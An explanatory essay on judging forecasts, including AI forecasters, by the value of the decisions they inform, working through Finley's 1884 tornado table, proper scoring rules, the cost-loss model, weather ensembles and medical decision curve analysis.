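# Judging AI forecasts by the value of the decisions they inform

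## What does an accuracy figure leave out?

Forecast evaluation compares forecasts with what later happened. Meteorologists call it verification, doctors speak of validating a prediction model, and the builders of AI forecasting systems run benchmarks. All three groups usually report an accuracy score, which measures how closely the forecasts matched the outcomes. Other researchers study what forecasts are worth to people who have to act on them, such as a grower deciding whether to protect a crop or a surgeon choosing between two operations. A forecast can score well on accuracy and poorly on value, or the reverse. Meteorologists encountered this problem in a dispute over tornado forecasts that began in 1884.

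### Finley's tornadoes

In the spring of 1884, John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, ran an experiment in tornado forecasting. He used weather maps drawn each morning and afternoon to classify conditions in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States as favorable or unfavorable for tornadoes, usually for an eight-hour period. He published the results in July, and the share of correct forecasts was generally above 95%. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) pools the figures for March to May into a two-by-two table and, as Finley did, counts "favorable" as a forecast of a tornado.

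| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 (hits) | 72 (false alarms) | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 (misses) | 2,680 (correct "no" calls) | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Tornadoes occurred in 51 of the 2,803 cases, so the base rate, or how often the event happens overall, was 1.8%. Doctors call the base rate prevalence, and weather forecasters use "climatology" for a forecast that always gives the base rate as its probability. Finley was right in 2,708 of the 2,803 cases, counting both hits and correct "no" calls, which is an accuracy of 96.6%.

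Two months later, G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that anyone could do better by always saying "no tornado". That forecast would have been right on 98.2% of the 2,803 occasions.

Switching from Finley's forecasts to always forecasting "no tornado" removes 72 false alarms and turns 28 hits into misses, for a net gain of 44 correct forecasts. Accuracy rises because it counts a false alarm and a missed tornado as one error each. A household that would rather sit through three false alarms than get no warning of one tornado should still prefer Finley's forecasts.

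Gilbert himself objected that Finley had treated "tornado" and "no tornado" as equally hard to forecast, although "no tornado" was nearly always true. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle later blamed the averaging of two unlike classes of forecast. Finley's "no tornado" forecasts were right 99.1% of the time, and his tornado forecasts were right 28% of the time. He forecast 55% of the tornadoes that occurred.

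Those counts are themselves uncertain. Finley had reports from about 800 stations, which he considered too few to cover the districts. He credited a tornado forecast only if the funnel cloud's path lay clearly inside the district during the forecast period. Some of the 72 forecasts counted as false alarms may have been followed by tornadoes that nobody reported or that passed just outside the district boundary.

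Gilbert and Doolittle both proposed replacements for percentage correct that corrected for luck. Someone scattering 100 tornado warnings at random over the 2,803 cases would expect about 1.8 hits. Gilbert subtracted this number from both Finley's 28 hits and the 123 cases in which a tornado was either forecast or seen, then divided the first result by the second to get 0.216. Doolittle's formula gives 0.142, and one from the philosopher Charles Peirce gives 0.523. The same table can therefore score 97%, 52%, 22% or 14%, depending on the formula. Gilbert's and Doolittle's corrections show that always forecasting no tornado takes no skill, but neither accounts for how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

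### Probabilities in place of yes and no

Finley could forecast only yes or no, so his forecasts must have left out much of what he knew. A probability keeps more of that information. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) gives the example of two models that put 55% and 95% on the same event. As yes-or-no predictions they are identical, though one model is far more confident than the other. A probability also lets the person who bears the consequences decide when to act. That person's decision threshold is the forecast probability at or above which they should act, and two people reading the same forecast can have very different thresholds.

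Scoring probabilities takes more care than counting correct predictions. Suppose a forecaster gives each of five towns a chance of rain, and it rains only in A and B. The table compares that forecast with two others, one that divides each probability by 100 and one that gives every town a 40% chance, which is the base rate for the five towns.

| | Rain? | Forecast | Forecast ÷ 100 | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
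| Town A | yes | 60% | 0.6% | 40% |
| Town B | yes | 30% | 0.3% | 40% |
| Town C | no | 40% | 0.4% | 40% |
| Town D | no | 20% | 0.2% | 40% |
| Town E | no | 10% | 0.1% | 40% |
| AUROC | | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Brier score | | 0.172 | 0.396 | 0.240 |

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it should rain on about thirty of them. Five towns are too few for a proper check, but the middle forecast is clearly miscalibrated, since it implies rain in about one town in three hundred. The flat 40% forecast matches the observed frequency exactly but doesn't help anyone tell the wet towns from the dry ones.

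That ability is called discrimination, which is how well a forecast gives higher probabilities to the cases where the event occurs. The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of events caught against the share of non-events wrongly flagged as the threshold for flagging is lowered. An easier way to get the same number is to pair every case where the event happened with every case where it did not, and find the share of pairs in which the event case had the higher probability. The five towns make six pairs. Town A has a higher probability than all three dry towns, and town B has a higher probability than D and E but a lower one than C, so the AUROC is five out of six, or 0.83. A forecast with no discrimination gets 0.5.

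AUROC depends only on how a model ranks cases, so dividing every probability by 100 leaves it unchanged. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumor is malignant. In data on 894 women, ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91. Dividing its outputs by 100 would not change that figure, but a surgeon who followed the new probabilities would withhold the more extensive operation even from women at extremely high risk.

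The Brier score picks up both kinds of fault. It is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Town A contributes (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16, town B contributes 0.49, and the five towns average 0.172. Lower scores are better, with 0 being perfect and 1 the worst possible. Someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25, as the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* notes.

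A forecast can get a low Brier score without any skill. Always forecasting the base rate *b* scores *b*(1 − *b*), which is 0.0179 for Finley's tornadoes and requires no meteorology. Finley's own score is worse if "favorable" is read as 100% and his other forecasts as 0%, because his Brier score is then his error rate, 0.034. But that reading is unfair to him, because "favorable" never meant certain. If he had instead said 28% wherever he wrote "favorable" and 0.85% elsewhere, which are the tornado frequencies calculated in hindsight, the same judgments would have scored 0.0153, beating the base-rate forecast by 14%. This improvement is algebraically the same as Doolittle's 0.142. Finley did know something about tornadoes, but the yes-or-no format and the percentage score together hid it.

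### Scores that reward honesty

Unlike percentage correct, the Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a website that runs forecasting tournaments, shows how a rule without this property can reward dishonesty. Suppose forecasters are scored by the probability they gave to whatever happened, and are asked for the chance of rolling a six on a fair die. The honest answer, 17%, scores 0.72 on average, while a dishonest 5% scores 0.80. Metaculus therefore bases its scores on the logarithm of that probability. On this scale, 17% averages −0.45, which is better than −0.54 for 5% and −0.51 for an overcautious 30%.

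Percentage correct fails in this way when events are rare. A forecaster who thinks a tornado has a 28% chance, and who wants to be right as often as possible, should say "no tornado", as they should at any chance below 50%. The score therefore rewards Gilbert's empty strategy. Van Calster and colleagues extend the objection to every measure based on sorting cases into high and low risk, including accuracy, because all of them are improper at medically relevant thresholds other than 50% or the prevalence.

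This problem also affects AI systems, since developers tune and select models by their scores. In *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour*, Taggart and Loveday (2026) examined SEEPS, a widely used score for rainfall forecasts from both physics-based and machine-learning weather models. They found that it can favor substantially wetter forecasts in dry climates and substantially drier ones in wet climates, even when the forecaster's beliefs about the coming rain are the same in both places. A model could therefore improve its SEEPS ranking by learning to shift its forecasts in this way, without getting better at predicting the weather.

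### Consistency, quality and value

Allan Murphy's 1993 essay *What is a good forecast?* separates three things people mean when they call a forecast good. Consistency is the match between the forecast and what the forecaster believes. Quality is the match between the forecasts and what happened. Value is the benefit, financial or otherwise, that decision makers gain by using the forecasts.

Proper scoring rules protect consistency, the match between a forecast and what the forecaster believes. Calibration, AUROC and the Brier score describe quality, the match between forecasts and outcomes. Value differs from both because it depends on people the forecaster may never meet, and specifically on what they can do, what it costs them, and what they would have done without the forecast.

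Murphy reported that the relationship between a forecast's quality and its value is nonlinear, and that value can even fall as quality rises unless one accounts for the multiple dimensions of quality. Finley's table is a crude illustration. Replacing his forecasts with a constant "no tornado" raises accuracy by 1.6 percentage points but leaves the public with no warnings.

The idea predates the essay. In 1889 a meteorologist named Clayton observed that making a forecast more specific tends to make it more valuable but less often right, so a service that tries to maximize its success rate has a reason to stay vague. A year later Nichols wrote of the US weather service that "the proper test of the service is its value to the community". As Murphy recounts, Nichols saw that this test requires comparing how people fare when they use the forecasts with how they would fare relying on experience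 and ordinary weather signs.

Medical researchers have independently reached the same position. Van Calster and colleagues consider statistical measures essential for evaluating a model, but they say good discrimination and calibration are not enough to conclude that it should guide decisions about surgery. There is also no AUROC above which a model becomes useful.

### AI forecasters on the scoreboard

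Reports on AI forecasters focus almost entirely on forecast quality. A prominent example is FutureEval, a series of tournaments in which Metaculus compares AI forecasting bots with professional human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. The gap was 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026.

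The points are differences in log score multiplied by 100. On yes-or-no questions, a forecaster would earn a lead of 0.26 by putting 50.13% on the right answer every time a rival put 50%. That lead is tiny and may be due to chance. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about 93% of the time (p = 0.935). The humans did better in the individual rankings, where four of the ten professionals finished ahead of every bot. The bot team in this comparison pooled only the ten best bots. A team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12.08 points.

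An organization that wants probabilities on a broad mix of short-range questions, and is choosing between hiring ten professionals and running ten top bots, now has little reason to pay extra for the professionals' average accuracy. Because the score is proper, the organization can also be fairly confident that neither group earned its result by reporting probabilities it didn't believe.

An average score doesn't show how errors are distributed across questions. Metaculus reported that in the spring round the professionals outscored the bots on 64% of the 99 shared questions but finished only 1.25 points ahead, because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Two users who each cared about a few of those questions could reasonably have preferred different teams.

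The log score also penalizes errors without regard to how they affect the user's decision. Suppose a user should act whenever the probability is 20% or more. If one forecaster says 99%, another says 99.9%, and the event doesn't happen, the second loses 230 points more than the first, even though the user would have acted on either forecast. If the forecasts are instead 18% and 22%, the scores differ by only 20 points if the event happens and 5 if it doesn't, but the user would act only on the 22% forecast.

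Brier scores have the same problem, and each also needs to be compared with the score from always stating the base rate. Li and colleagues gave six language models 3,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, with no access to news or search. On questions that resolved after June 2025, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, a modest improvement on the roughly 0.216 that always stating the base rate would have scored. The models date from 2025 and had no search, so these results are a poor guide to what current systems with search can do. Scores varied far more by subject than among the Claude models. Opus 4.6 scored 0.129 on weather and 0.229 on geopolitics. Its predecessor Opus 4.1, which was only 0.009 better overall, scored 0.102 on the same geopolitical questions. There were just 34 of those questions, so the gap could be partly luck, but it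 would still matter to a reader making a geopolitical decision, and it can't be seen in the overall score.

The choice of reference also matters for headlines about parity. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably caught up with people who have outstanding forecasting records, on the institute's own benchmark. *The copier line*, a critique posted on a forum, compared the same field with the market price that forecasters could see when they answered. Of 527 forecasters, 442 scored worse than that price, and none demonstrably beat it. This is the same kind of comparison as Nichols's. To a person who can look up the market price for free, a forecaster as good as the best humans is worth paying for only on questions where the forecast is closer to the truth than the price and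 falls on the other side of that person's decision threshold.

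## How does the cost–loss model put a value on a forecast?

One of the simplest decisions a forecast can inform is whether to pay for protection against something that may not happen. A fruit grower can light heaters on a cold night, or leave them off and risk losing the crop. The cost–loss model describes this choice with two numbers: C, the cost of protecting, and L, the loss that protection would prevent. Depending on the decision and the weather, the user pays one of these amounts:

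| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| User protects | C | C |
| User does not protect | L | 0 |

C has to be smaller than L, or protection would never be worth buying.

### When to act

Suppose the forecast gives the event a probability *p*. Protecting costs C whatever happens. Going without protection costs L with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, so over many such occasions it costs *p*L on average. The user should therefore protect when

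*p*L > C, or equivalently *p* > C/L

The cost–loss ratio, C/L, is this user's decision threshold. If a night of heating costs $1,000 and frost would destroy a $10,000 crop, the ratio is 0.1 and the grower should light the heaters whenever the chance of frost exceeds 10%. About nine in ten nights with a chance just above 10% will be frost-free. The grower can accept heating unnecessarily on those nights because one lost crop costs as much as ten nights of heating.

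The ratio also shows how many false alarms a user should accept to avoid one miss. A false alarm wastes C, while a miss costs L − C more than protecting would have. At a ratio of 0.1, a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. Richardson (2014), of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, pointed out that users without explicit costs still know how the two errors compare for them. A household that would accept up to three false alarms to avoid missing one tornado has a ratio of 0.25, even if it has never put a price on its safety.

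Few people have measured real cost–loss ratios, but the known ones are low. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* lists published figures of 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel onto aircraft and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. These users should take precautions even when the chance of bad weather is far below 50%, and expect most of those precautions to prove unnecessary.

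### Finley's forecasts, valued

The value of a series of forecasts depends on what the user would have paid without them. A user who knows only the base rate can either always protect or never protect, and will choose whichever is cheaper. At the other extreme, a user with perfect forecasts would protect only when the event was coming. Let *h*, *f* and *m* be the shares of all occasions that are hits, false alarms and misses, and let *o* be the base rate. The average expense per occasion is then:

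- with the forecast: E(forecast) = (*h* + *f*)C + *m*L
- with the base rate alone: E(base rate) = the smaller of C and *o*L
- with a perfect forecast: E(perfect) = *o*C

Relative economic value is the saving from the forecast as a share of the saving from a perfect one:

V = [E(base rate) − E(forecast)] / [E(base rate) − E(perfect)]

A perfect forecast has a value of 1. A forecast has a value of 0 if it saves nothing beyond what the base rate allows, and a negative value if it leaves its user worse off.

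Suppose someone with a ratio of 0.1 protected every time Finley forecast a tornado. Over all 2,803 cases, in units of L, the 100 protections would have cost 10 and the 23 missed tornadoes would have cost 23, for a total of 33. Never protecting would have cost 51, one for each tornado, and always protecting would have cost 280. Perfect forecasts would have cost 5.1. Compared with never protecting, Finley's forecasts therefore saved this user 18 of a possible 45.9, a value of 0.39. The table repeats the calculation for other ratios.

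| C/L | Finley's forecasts | Base rate alone | Perfect forecasts | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 23.5 | 14.0 (always protect) | 0.3 | −0.69 |
| 0.01 | 24.0 | 28.0 (always protect) | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 0.018 | 24.8 | 51.0 (either) | 0.9 | 0.52 |
| 0.1 | 33.0 | 51.0 (never protect) | 5.1 | 0.39 |
| 0.25 | 48.0 | 51.0 (never protect) | 12.8 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 73.0 | 51.0 (never protect) | 25.5 | −0.86 |

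The household with a ratio of 0.25 did slightly better with Finley's forecasts than with none. At a ratio of 0.5, a miss is as bad as a false alarm, and percentage correct also weights them equally. Gilbert's observation that always saying "no tornado" beats Finley therefore holds for a user with that ratio, but not for one with a ratio of 0.1.

Finley's forecasts have positive value only for users whose cost–loss ratio is between about 0.0085 and 0.28. These limits are how often a tornado occurred after he forecast none (0.85%) and after he forecast one (28%). A user with a ratio above 0.28 should not protect even when Finley forecast a tornado, and one with a ratio below 0.0085 should protect even when he did not. The negative values in the table are for users outside these limits who followed his forecasts anyway. If they had known his record and ignored his forecasts, their value would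 have been zero.

### Why value peaks at the base rate

The forecast is most valuable, at 0.52, to a user whose cost–loss ratio equals the base rate of 1.8%. For that user, always protecting costs the same as never protecting, so the base rate doesn't favor either policy and the forecast can help most. For any other user, one of the two policies costs less, and the forecast has to improve on that one.

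The algebra shows what happens on either side of the peak. Let H be the hit rate, the share of events that the forecaster predicted, and F the false alarm rate, the share of non-events for which the forecaster wrongly predicted the event. Substituting these into the formula for V gives:

- for ratios above the base rate: V = H − F × [(1 − *o*)/*o*] × [C/(L − C)]
- for ratios below it: V = (1 − F) − (1 − H) × [*o*/(1 − *o*)] × [(L − C)/C]

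Without the forecast, a user whose cost–loss ratio is above the base rate would never protect. This user gains from the events the forecast catches and loses from its false alarms, which matter more as protection gets more expensive. A user whose ratio is below the base rate would always protect without the forecast. This user gains from skipping protection on quiet days and loses from the misses, which matter more as protection gets cheaper. When the ratio equals the base rate, the bracketed terms cancel and both formulas reduce to H − F, which for Finley is 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523.

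This is the same number that Peirce's formula gave for Finley's table in 1884, so Peirce had calculated the greatest value the forecasts could have for any user. The width of the range with positive value, 0.271, is the score Clayton proposed in 1927. Murphy shows that Doolittle's score is the product of Peirce's and Clayton's. Doolittle's 0.142 is therefore the height of Finley's value curve multiplied by the width of its positive part. The formulas gave different scores for Finley's forecasts because they measure different features of the same curve.

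### Who gains from a probability

A yes-or-no forecast has a built-in threshold that suits some users and not others. *On the Economic Value of Ensemble Based Weather Forecasts* (Zhu, Toth and colleagues, 2001) describes two hypothetical farmers in a place where frost occurs 20% of the time. Both pay the same for protection, but one stands to lose far more, so their cost–loss ratios are 0.05 and 0.9. We can add a third farmer with a ratio of 0.3 and assume a season of 200 nights.

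A well-calibrated forecaster puts the chance of frost at 2% on 100 nights, 20% on 70, 50% on 10 and 95% on 20. Frost follows on 2, 14, 5 and 19 of those nights, or 40 in all. If the farmers insist on a yes or no, the forecaster says "frost" whenever the chance is 50% or more. Each farmer's expenses for the season, in units of that farmer's own L, would be:

| Farmer's C/L | Base rate alone | Following yes or no | Using probabilities | Perfect forecasts |
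|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 | 17.5 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 40 | 25 | 25 | 12 |
| 0.9 | 40 | 43 | 39 | 36 |

The farmer with a ratio of 0.05 would normally protect every night. Following the yes-or-no forecast would leave the crop exposed on 170 nights, 16 of them with frost. With probabilities, this farmer can skip protection on just the 100 safest nights and save 3. The farmer with a ratio of 0.9 would normally never protect, but can use the probabilities to pick out the 20 nights when frost is nearly certain. The farmer with a ratio of 0.3 makes the same decisions with either forecast, because the forecaster's cut-off happens to suit that ratio.

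Relative value can make a small saving look large. For the farmer with a ratio of 0.9, the probabilities have a relative value of 0.25 but reduce expenses only from 40 to 39. Protection is so expensive for this farmer that even perfect forecasts would save only 4.

### From Ångström to ensembles

The reasoning behind the threshold is older than the model. In his history, Murphy credits Peirce with what may be the first mathematical treatment of forecast value, a formula for the average profit per prediction. In 1890 Nichols argued that "the greater the importance the smaller need be the probability involved", so a probability too low for an ordinary weather prediction could still justify a tornado warning.

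Richardson traces the cost–loss model to Anders Ångström's 1922 paper on weather warnings. Glenn Brier, who devised the Brier score, and J. C. Thompson published a formal derivation of the C/L rule in 1955. In *Weather Information and Economic Decisions*, Nelson and Winter (1960) worked out the dollar value of forecasts for several business decisions. They concluded that forecasters could make forecasts more valuable, without making them more skillful, by communicating what they knew in a better form.

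*The Potential Economic Benefits of Improvements in Weather Forecasting* (Thompson, 1972), a NASA-funded study, surveyed American farms and businesses and estimated that adequate warnings could avert $5.3 billion of weather losses a year. Because protection also costs money, the study put the total further saving available at $739 million. Of this, $417 million would require scientific advances. The other $322 million would come from telling users how uncertain the existing forecasts were, so that each could decide when to act. Many of the survey's loss figures were estimates, so the totals are rough.

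In 1977 Murphy compared the value of base-rate, yes-or-no and probability forecasts to a user with a given cost–loss ratio. At that time a forecaster had to judge the probability or work it out from past errors. In the 1990s, weather centers began producing probabilities with ensembles. They ran a weather model many times from slightly different starting conditions and used the share of runs in which the event occurred as its probability. A center then had to choose whether to use its computing time for an ensemble or for a single, more detailed forecast, and it could compare the two with value curves. Researchers now use the same curves to judge AI weather models.

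Richardson, in *Obtaining economic value from the EPS*, applied the model to the European Centre's ensemble in January and February 1998. One test used six-day forecasts of whether the air about 1.5 km above Europe would be more than 4 °C warmer than normal. A user with a cost–loss ratio of 0.1 would have got 40% of the value of perfect forecasts by acting whenever the probability was at least 10%, but nothing by waiting for 50%. Richardson gave a fuller account in *Skill and relative economic value of the ECMWF ensemble prediction system* (2000).

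Richardson compared a single run of the model with the ensemble, using forecasts of more than 1 mm of rain five days ahead in the winter of 2001–02. The single run gave users with cost–loss ratios near 0.3 up to 40% of the value of a perfect forecast, but it had no value to those with ratios above 0.6 or below 0.2. The ensemble was more valuable to every user and useful over a much wider range of ratios. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, reported a similar pattern for rainfall over Europe in the summer of 2014. The ensemble was more valuable than the Centre's high-resolution forecast at every ratio, and the high-resolution forecast had no value for users with very high or very low ratios.

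These comparisons favor ensembles partly because a single run gives its user only one threshold. A meteorologist could turn that run into a probability by studying how often similar forecasts had been wrong, so it matters whether ensembles contain information that a single run lacks. To examine this, Zhu and colleagues used American forecasts from April to June 1999 to compare a 14-member ensemble with one higher-resolution run that needed about as much computing. The event was that the height of a mid-atmosphere pressure surface would be within a given tenth of its normal range, which had a base rate of 10%.

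One day ahead, the ensemble was better for most users, but the single high-resolution run was better for those with cost–loss ratios between roughly 0.2 and 0.5. Five days ahead, the ensemble was better for all users. Zhu and colleagues also compared the two systems' hit rates and false alarm rates directly, which removes the ensemble's advantage of having many thresholds. On that test, the single run was better up to four days ahead and worse after that. They attribute the ensemble's better results at longer range mainly to its ability to distinguish predictable days from unpredictable ones. A correction based on past errors is unlikely to capture all of that day-to-day variation.

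The ensemble still had negative value for users with very low ratios. The lowest nonzero probability that 14 runs can produce is one in 14, or about 7% before correction, which is too coarse a step for someone who should act at 1%. In an idealized calculation for an event with a 1% base rate, Richardson found that users with low ratios could benefit from ensembles of several hundred members.

### Thresholds chosen in hindsight

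The rule of acting above C/L assumes that the probabilities are calibrated, which raw ensemble output often isn't. If an event that half the runs predict happens only 40% of the time, the forecaster should relabel that forecast as 40%. Alternatively, an analyst can leave the probabilities alone and find the threshold that would have saved each user the most, by calculating a value curve for every threshold and keeping the highest value at each cost–loss ratio.

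The resulting curve is an upper bound on value because it uses outcomes the user could not have known when choosing a threshold. CAWCR's *Cost/loss model and the relative value*, a guide from an Australian weather research center, calls this upper bound "potential value". The actual value may be lower if conditions change or the past sample was too small to identify the best threshold.

Finley's table shows how easily this can happen. With yes-or-no forecasts, the only choice to make in hindsight is whether to follow them. The household with a cost–loss ratio of 0.25 should follow Finley because 28 of his 100 tornado forecasts came true and it needs 25 to break even. If his underlying success rate was 28%, another hundred forecasts would still produce fewer than 25 hits about one time in five. An ensemble with 50 members offers 50 thresholds to choose from, so there are more chances for one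 to look best by luck.

Finley's later record does look worse. Murphy reports that a meteorologist named Curtis checked the forecasts for June 1885 and found that they scored 0.14 on Gilbert's score, down from 0.216 the year before. The comparison is imperfect because the two figures cover different months and Curtis scored the forecasts district by district.

Richardson's 2000 study chose thresholds using the same forecasts it evaluated. Zhu and colleagues avoided this by calibrating their ensemble on data from February 1999 and testing it on the following April to June. But they let the single runs benefit from hindsight, so their comparison probably understates the ensemble's advantage.

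Hindsight can also make a forecast look less valuable than it was. In the calculation, the user without forecasts chooses a policy as if they knew that tornadoes would occur in 51 of the 2,803 cases, which nobody knew in the spring of 1884. For users whose cost–loss ratios are close to the base rate, this can make the benchmark unrealistically hard to beat.

### Relaxing the assumptions

The basic model describes a user who has only two actions, knows C and L, and can prevent the entire loss by protecting. The user also cares only about average expense, and no decision affects the next one. Few real decisions meet all these conditions, but some of the conditions are easy to relax.

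If protection prevents only part of the loss, the model still works, but L should include only that part. Suppose heaters save half the crop. The other half is lost in every frost, with or without a forecast, so it cancels out when expenses are compared. Halving L raises the grower's cost–loss ratio from 0.1 to 0.2. Similarly, if protection had prevented only half of the tornado damage, the value of Finley's forecasts to the user whose ratio was originally 0.1 would have dropped from 0.39 to 0.20. The money saved would have fallen more sharply, from 18 times the full loss to 4 times.

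Richardson gives a general rule for cases where all four combinations of action and outcome have different expenses. The threshold is the extra expense of protecting when the event doesn't occur, divided by the sum of that expense and the amount protection saves when the event does occur. The formula for relative value stays the same, with this threshold in place of C/L.

Average expense is a poor guide for someone whom a single loss could ruin. Economists instead use utility, a measure of how much each outcome matters to the person. If paying nothing has a utility of 1 and suffering the full loss has a utility of 0, the user should act when the probability exceeds 1 minus the utility of paying C. For a user indifferent to risk, this threshold is again C/L.

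A risk-averse user has a lower threshold. Suppose the grower has $11,000 in total, including the $10,000 crop, and utility rises with the logarithm of wealth, so each further dollar lost hurts more. The threshold for buying $1,000 of protection then falls from 10% to about 4%. Thompson took a different approach and assumed that users with limited capital would try to minimize their largest possible loss instead of their average expense.

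Utility also helps when users can't state their costs. Richardson suggests asking them to choose, hypothetically, between paying for protection and running a stated risk of the worst outcome. Their threshold is the risk at which both options appeal to them equally. Users may find this easier to judge than the price of every consequence.

Many users have more than two options. Thompson found that different options and strategies made a considerable difference to individual users but generally had little effect on his estimate for the whole American economy.

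Repeated decisions are harder to handle because the right choice today can depend on what comes later. Suppose the grower with the $10,000 crop, who pays $1,000 a night for heating, will have to heat on five more nights after tonight. Losing the crop tonight would cost $10,000 but save $5,000 in future heating, for a net loss of $5,000. Tonight's threshold is therefore 20%, but it returns to 10% on the final night, when there is no future heating left to save.

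Making decisions in sequence can also change how a forecast's quality relates to its value. Liljas and Murphy, in a volume published by Tudor Rose, analyzed road authorities' decisions before a snowstorm about whether to wake their crews and whether to salt the roads. On a scale from 0 for base-rate information to 1 for perfect information, the best available forecasts had a quality of 0.725 and a value of 0.360.

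Decisions are also linked when a false alarm makes people less willing to respond next time. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, modeled this with Aesop's fable. Six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10 when they answer a call, and a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each. The cost–loss ratio is $60 to $600, or 0.1, so under the basic model the boy should cry wolf whenever the chance of a wolf is above 10%. But if frequent false alarms stop the villagers from coming, he should wait until he is more certain.

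How much more certain a forecaster should be before issuing a warning depends on how the villagers respond to warnings. In one version of the model, all forecast probabilities are equally common, and the share of people who respond equals the probability threshold for issuing a warning. The best threshold is then about 58%, even when protection costs almost nothing. Roulston and Smith note that this is close to the 60% threshold that Britain's Met Office used for early warnings of severe weather.

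When users were mildly intolerant of false alarms and the cost–loss ratio was 0.01, the best warning threshold was about 30%, which cut expected costs by more than half compared with warning at 1%. When events were rare and users were very intolerant, raising the threshold saved less than 5%, because these users respond only to warnings issued when the event is nearly certain, which seldom happens. Roulston and Smith chose these response curves for illustration and noted that how people's compliance varies with the warning threshold was poorly understood.

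## How does medicine measure the value of a prediction?

A surgeon deciding how to operate on an ovarian tumor faces a choice much like the fruit grower's. Extensive surgery helps a woman whose tumor is malignant, but puts a woman whose tumor is benign through a bigger operation than she needed. Nobody can price those outcomes the way a grower prices a night of heating. Medical statisticians therefore start from the decision threshold, which doctors find easier to state, and work backwards to the relative harms of the two possible mistakes.

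### From a threshold to an exchange rate

Suppose a surgeon prefers the extensive operation when the chance of cancer is above 10% and the conservative one when it is below. At exactly 10%, the surgeon is indifferent between them. On average, one in ten women with that risk has cancer, so the surgeon must judge that the benefit of extensive surgery to her equals the total harm to the other nine. This surgeon therefore regards a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary operation, and accepts up to nine unnecessary operations for each needed one.

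The reasoning works for any threshold *t*. Let B be the benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H the harm of treating someone who doesn't. Indifference at *t* means that

*t*B = (1 − *t*)H, so H/B = *t*/(1 − *t*)

The right-hand side is the odds of the threshold, which is 1 to 9 when *t* is 10%. Now take a policy that produces TP true positives (the doctors' term for hits) and FP false positives (false alarms) among N patients. Compared with treating no one, it does TP × B of good and FP × H of harm. Subtracting the harm and dividing by B and N gives the policy's net benefit:

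Net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Net benefit is measured in true positives per patient. According to *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019), a net benefit of 0.07 is worth as much as finding 7 diseased patients in every 100 without treating anyone unnecessarily. The paper compares the calculation to that of a wine importer who buys in euros, sells in dollars and needs an exchange rate to work out the profit. The formula has no term for missed cases, but each one still lowers a policy's net benefit because it means one fewer true positive.

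Doctors can follow two policies without any model. Treating no one has a net benefit of zero. Treating everyone finds every case and has a net benefit of

prevalence − (1 − prevalence) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Treating no one and treating everyone are the medical versions of never protecting and always protecting. A model has to beat both to be worth using. A decision curve plots the model's net benefit against the threshold, alongside a flat line at zero for treating no one and a falling line for treating everyone. The falling line starts at a net benefit equal to the prevalence and reaches zero where the threshold equals the prevalence.

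Vickers and Elkin introduced the method in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). They wanted to account for the consequences of predictions using only the data researchers had already tested a model on. They tried the method on models that predict whether prostate cancer has spread to the seminal vesicles. By May 2019 their paper had more than 1,000 citations, but Vickers and colleagues mention a well-respected epidemiologist who said he had found no more than a couple of people in the world who could explain what the curves meant.

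### The cost–loss model in other units

Net benefit is the saving from the cost–loss model, measured on a different scale. The proof takes three lines, with *h*, *f* and *m* again standing for the shares of hits, false alarms and misses:

1. Never protecting costs (*h* + *m*)L and following the forecast costs (*h* + *f*)C + *m*L, so the forecast saves *h*(L − C) − *f*C.
2. In units of L, that saving is *h*(1 − C/L) − *f*(C/L).
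3. Dividing by (1 − C/L) gives *h* − *f* × (C/L)/(1 − C/L), which is the net benefit at a threshold of C/L.

The division in the last line changes the unit from the whole loss to L − C, which is what a user gains from one hit.

The result holds for Finley's tornado table. Following Finley saved a user with a cost–loss ratio of 0.1 a total of 18 in units of L, and dividing by 0.9 gives 20. The net benefit formula gives the same number directly, since 28 hits minus one-ninth of the 72 false alarms is 20. This is 20/2,803 = 0.0071 per case. On a decision curve, Finley's line meets the "always protect" line at a threshold of 0.85% and falls to zero at 28%, the same limits as in the cost–loss model.

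Net benefit also leads to relative economic value. A perfect forecast has a net benefit equal to the base rate, so

V = [net benefit of forecast − net benefit of best default] / [base rate − net benefit of best default]

For Finley's user the best default was never to protect, so V is 20/51, or 0.39 as before.

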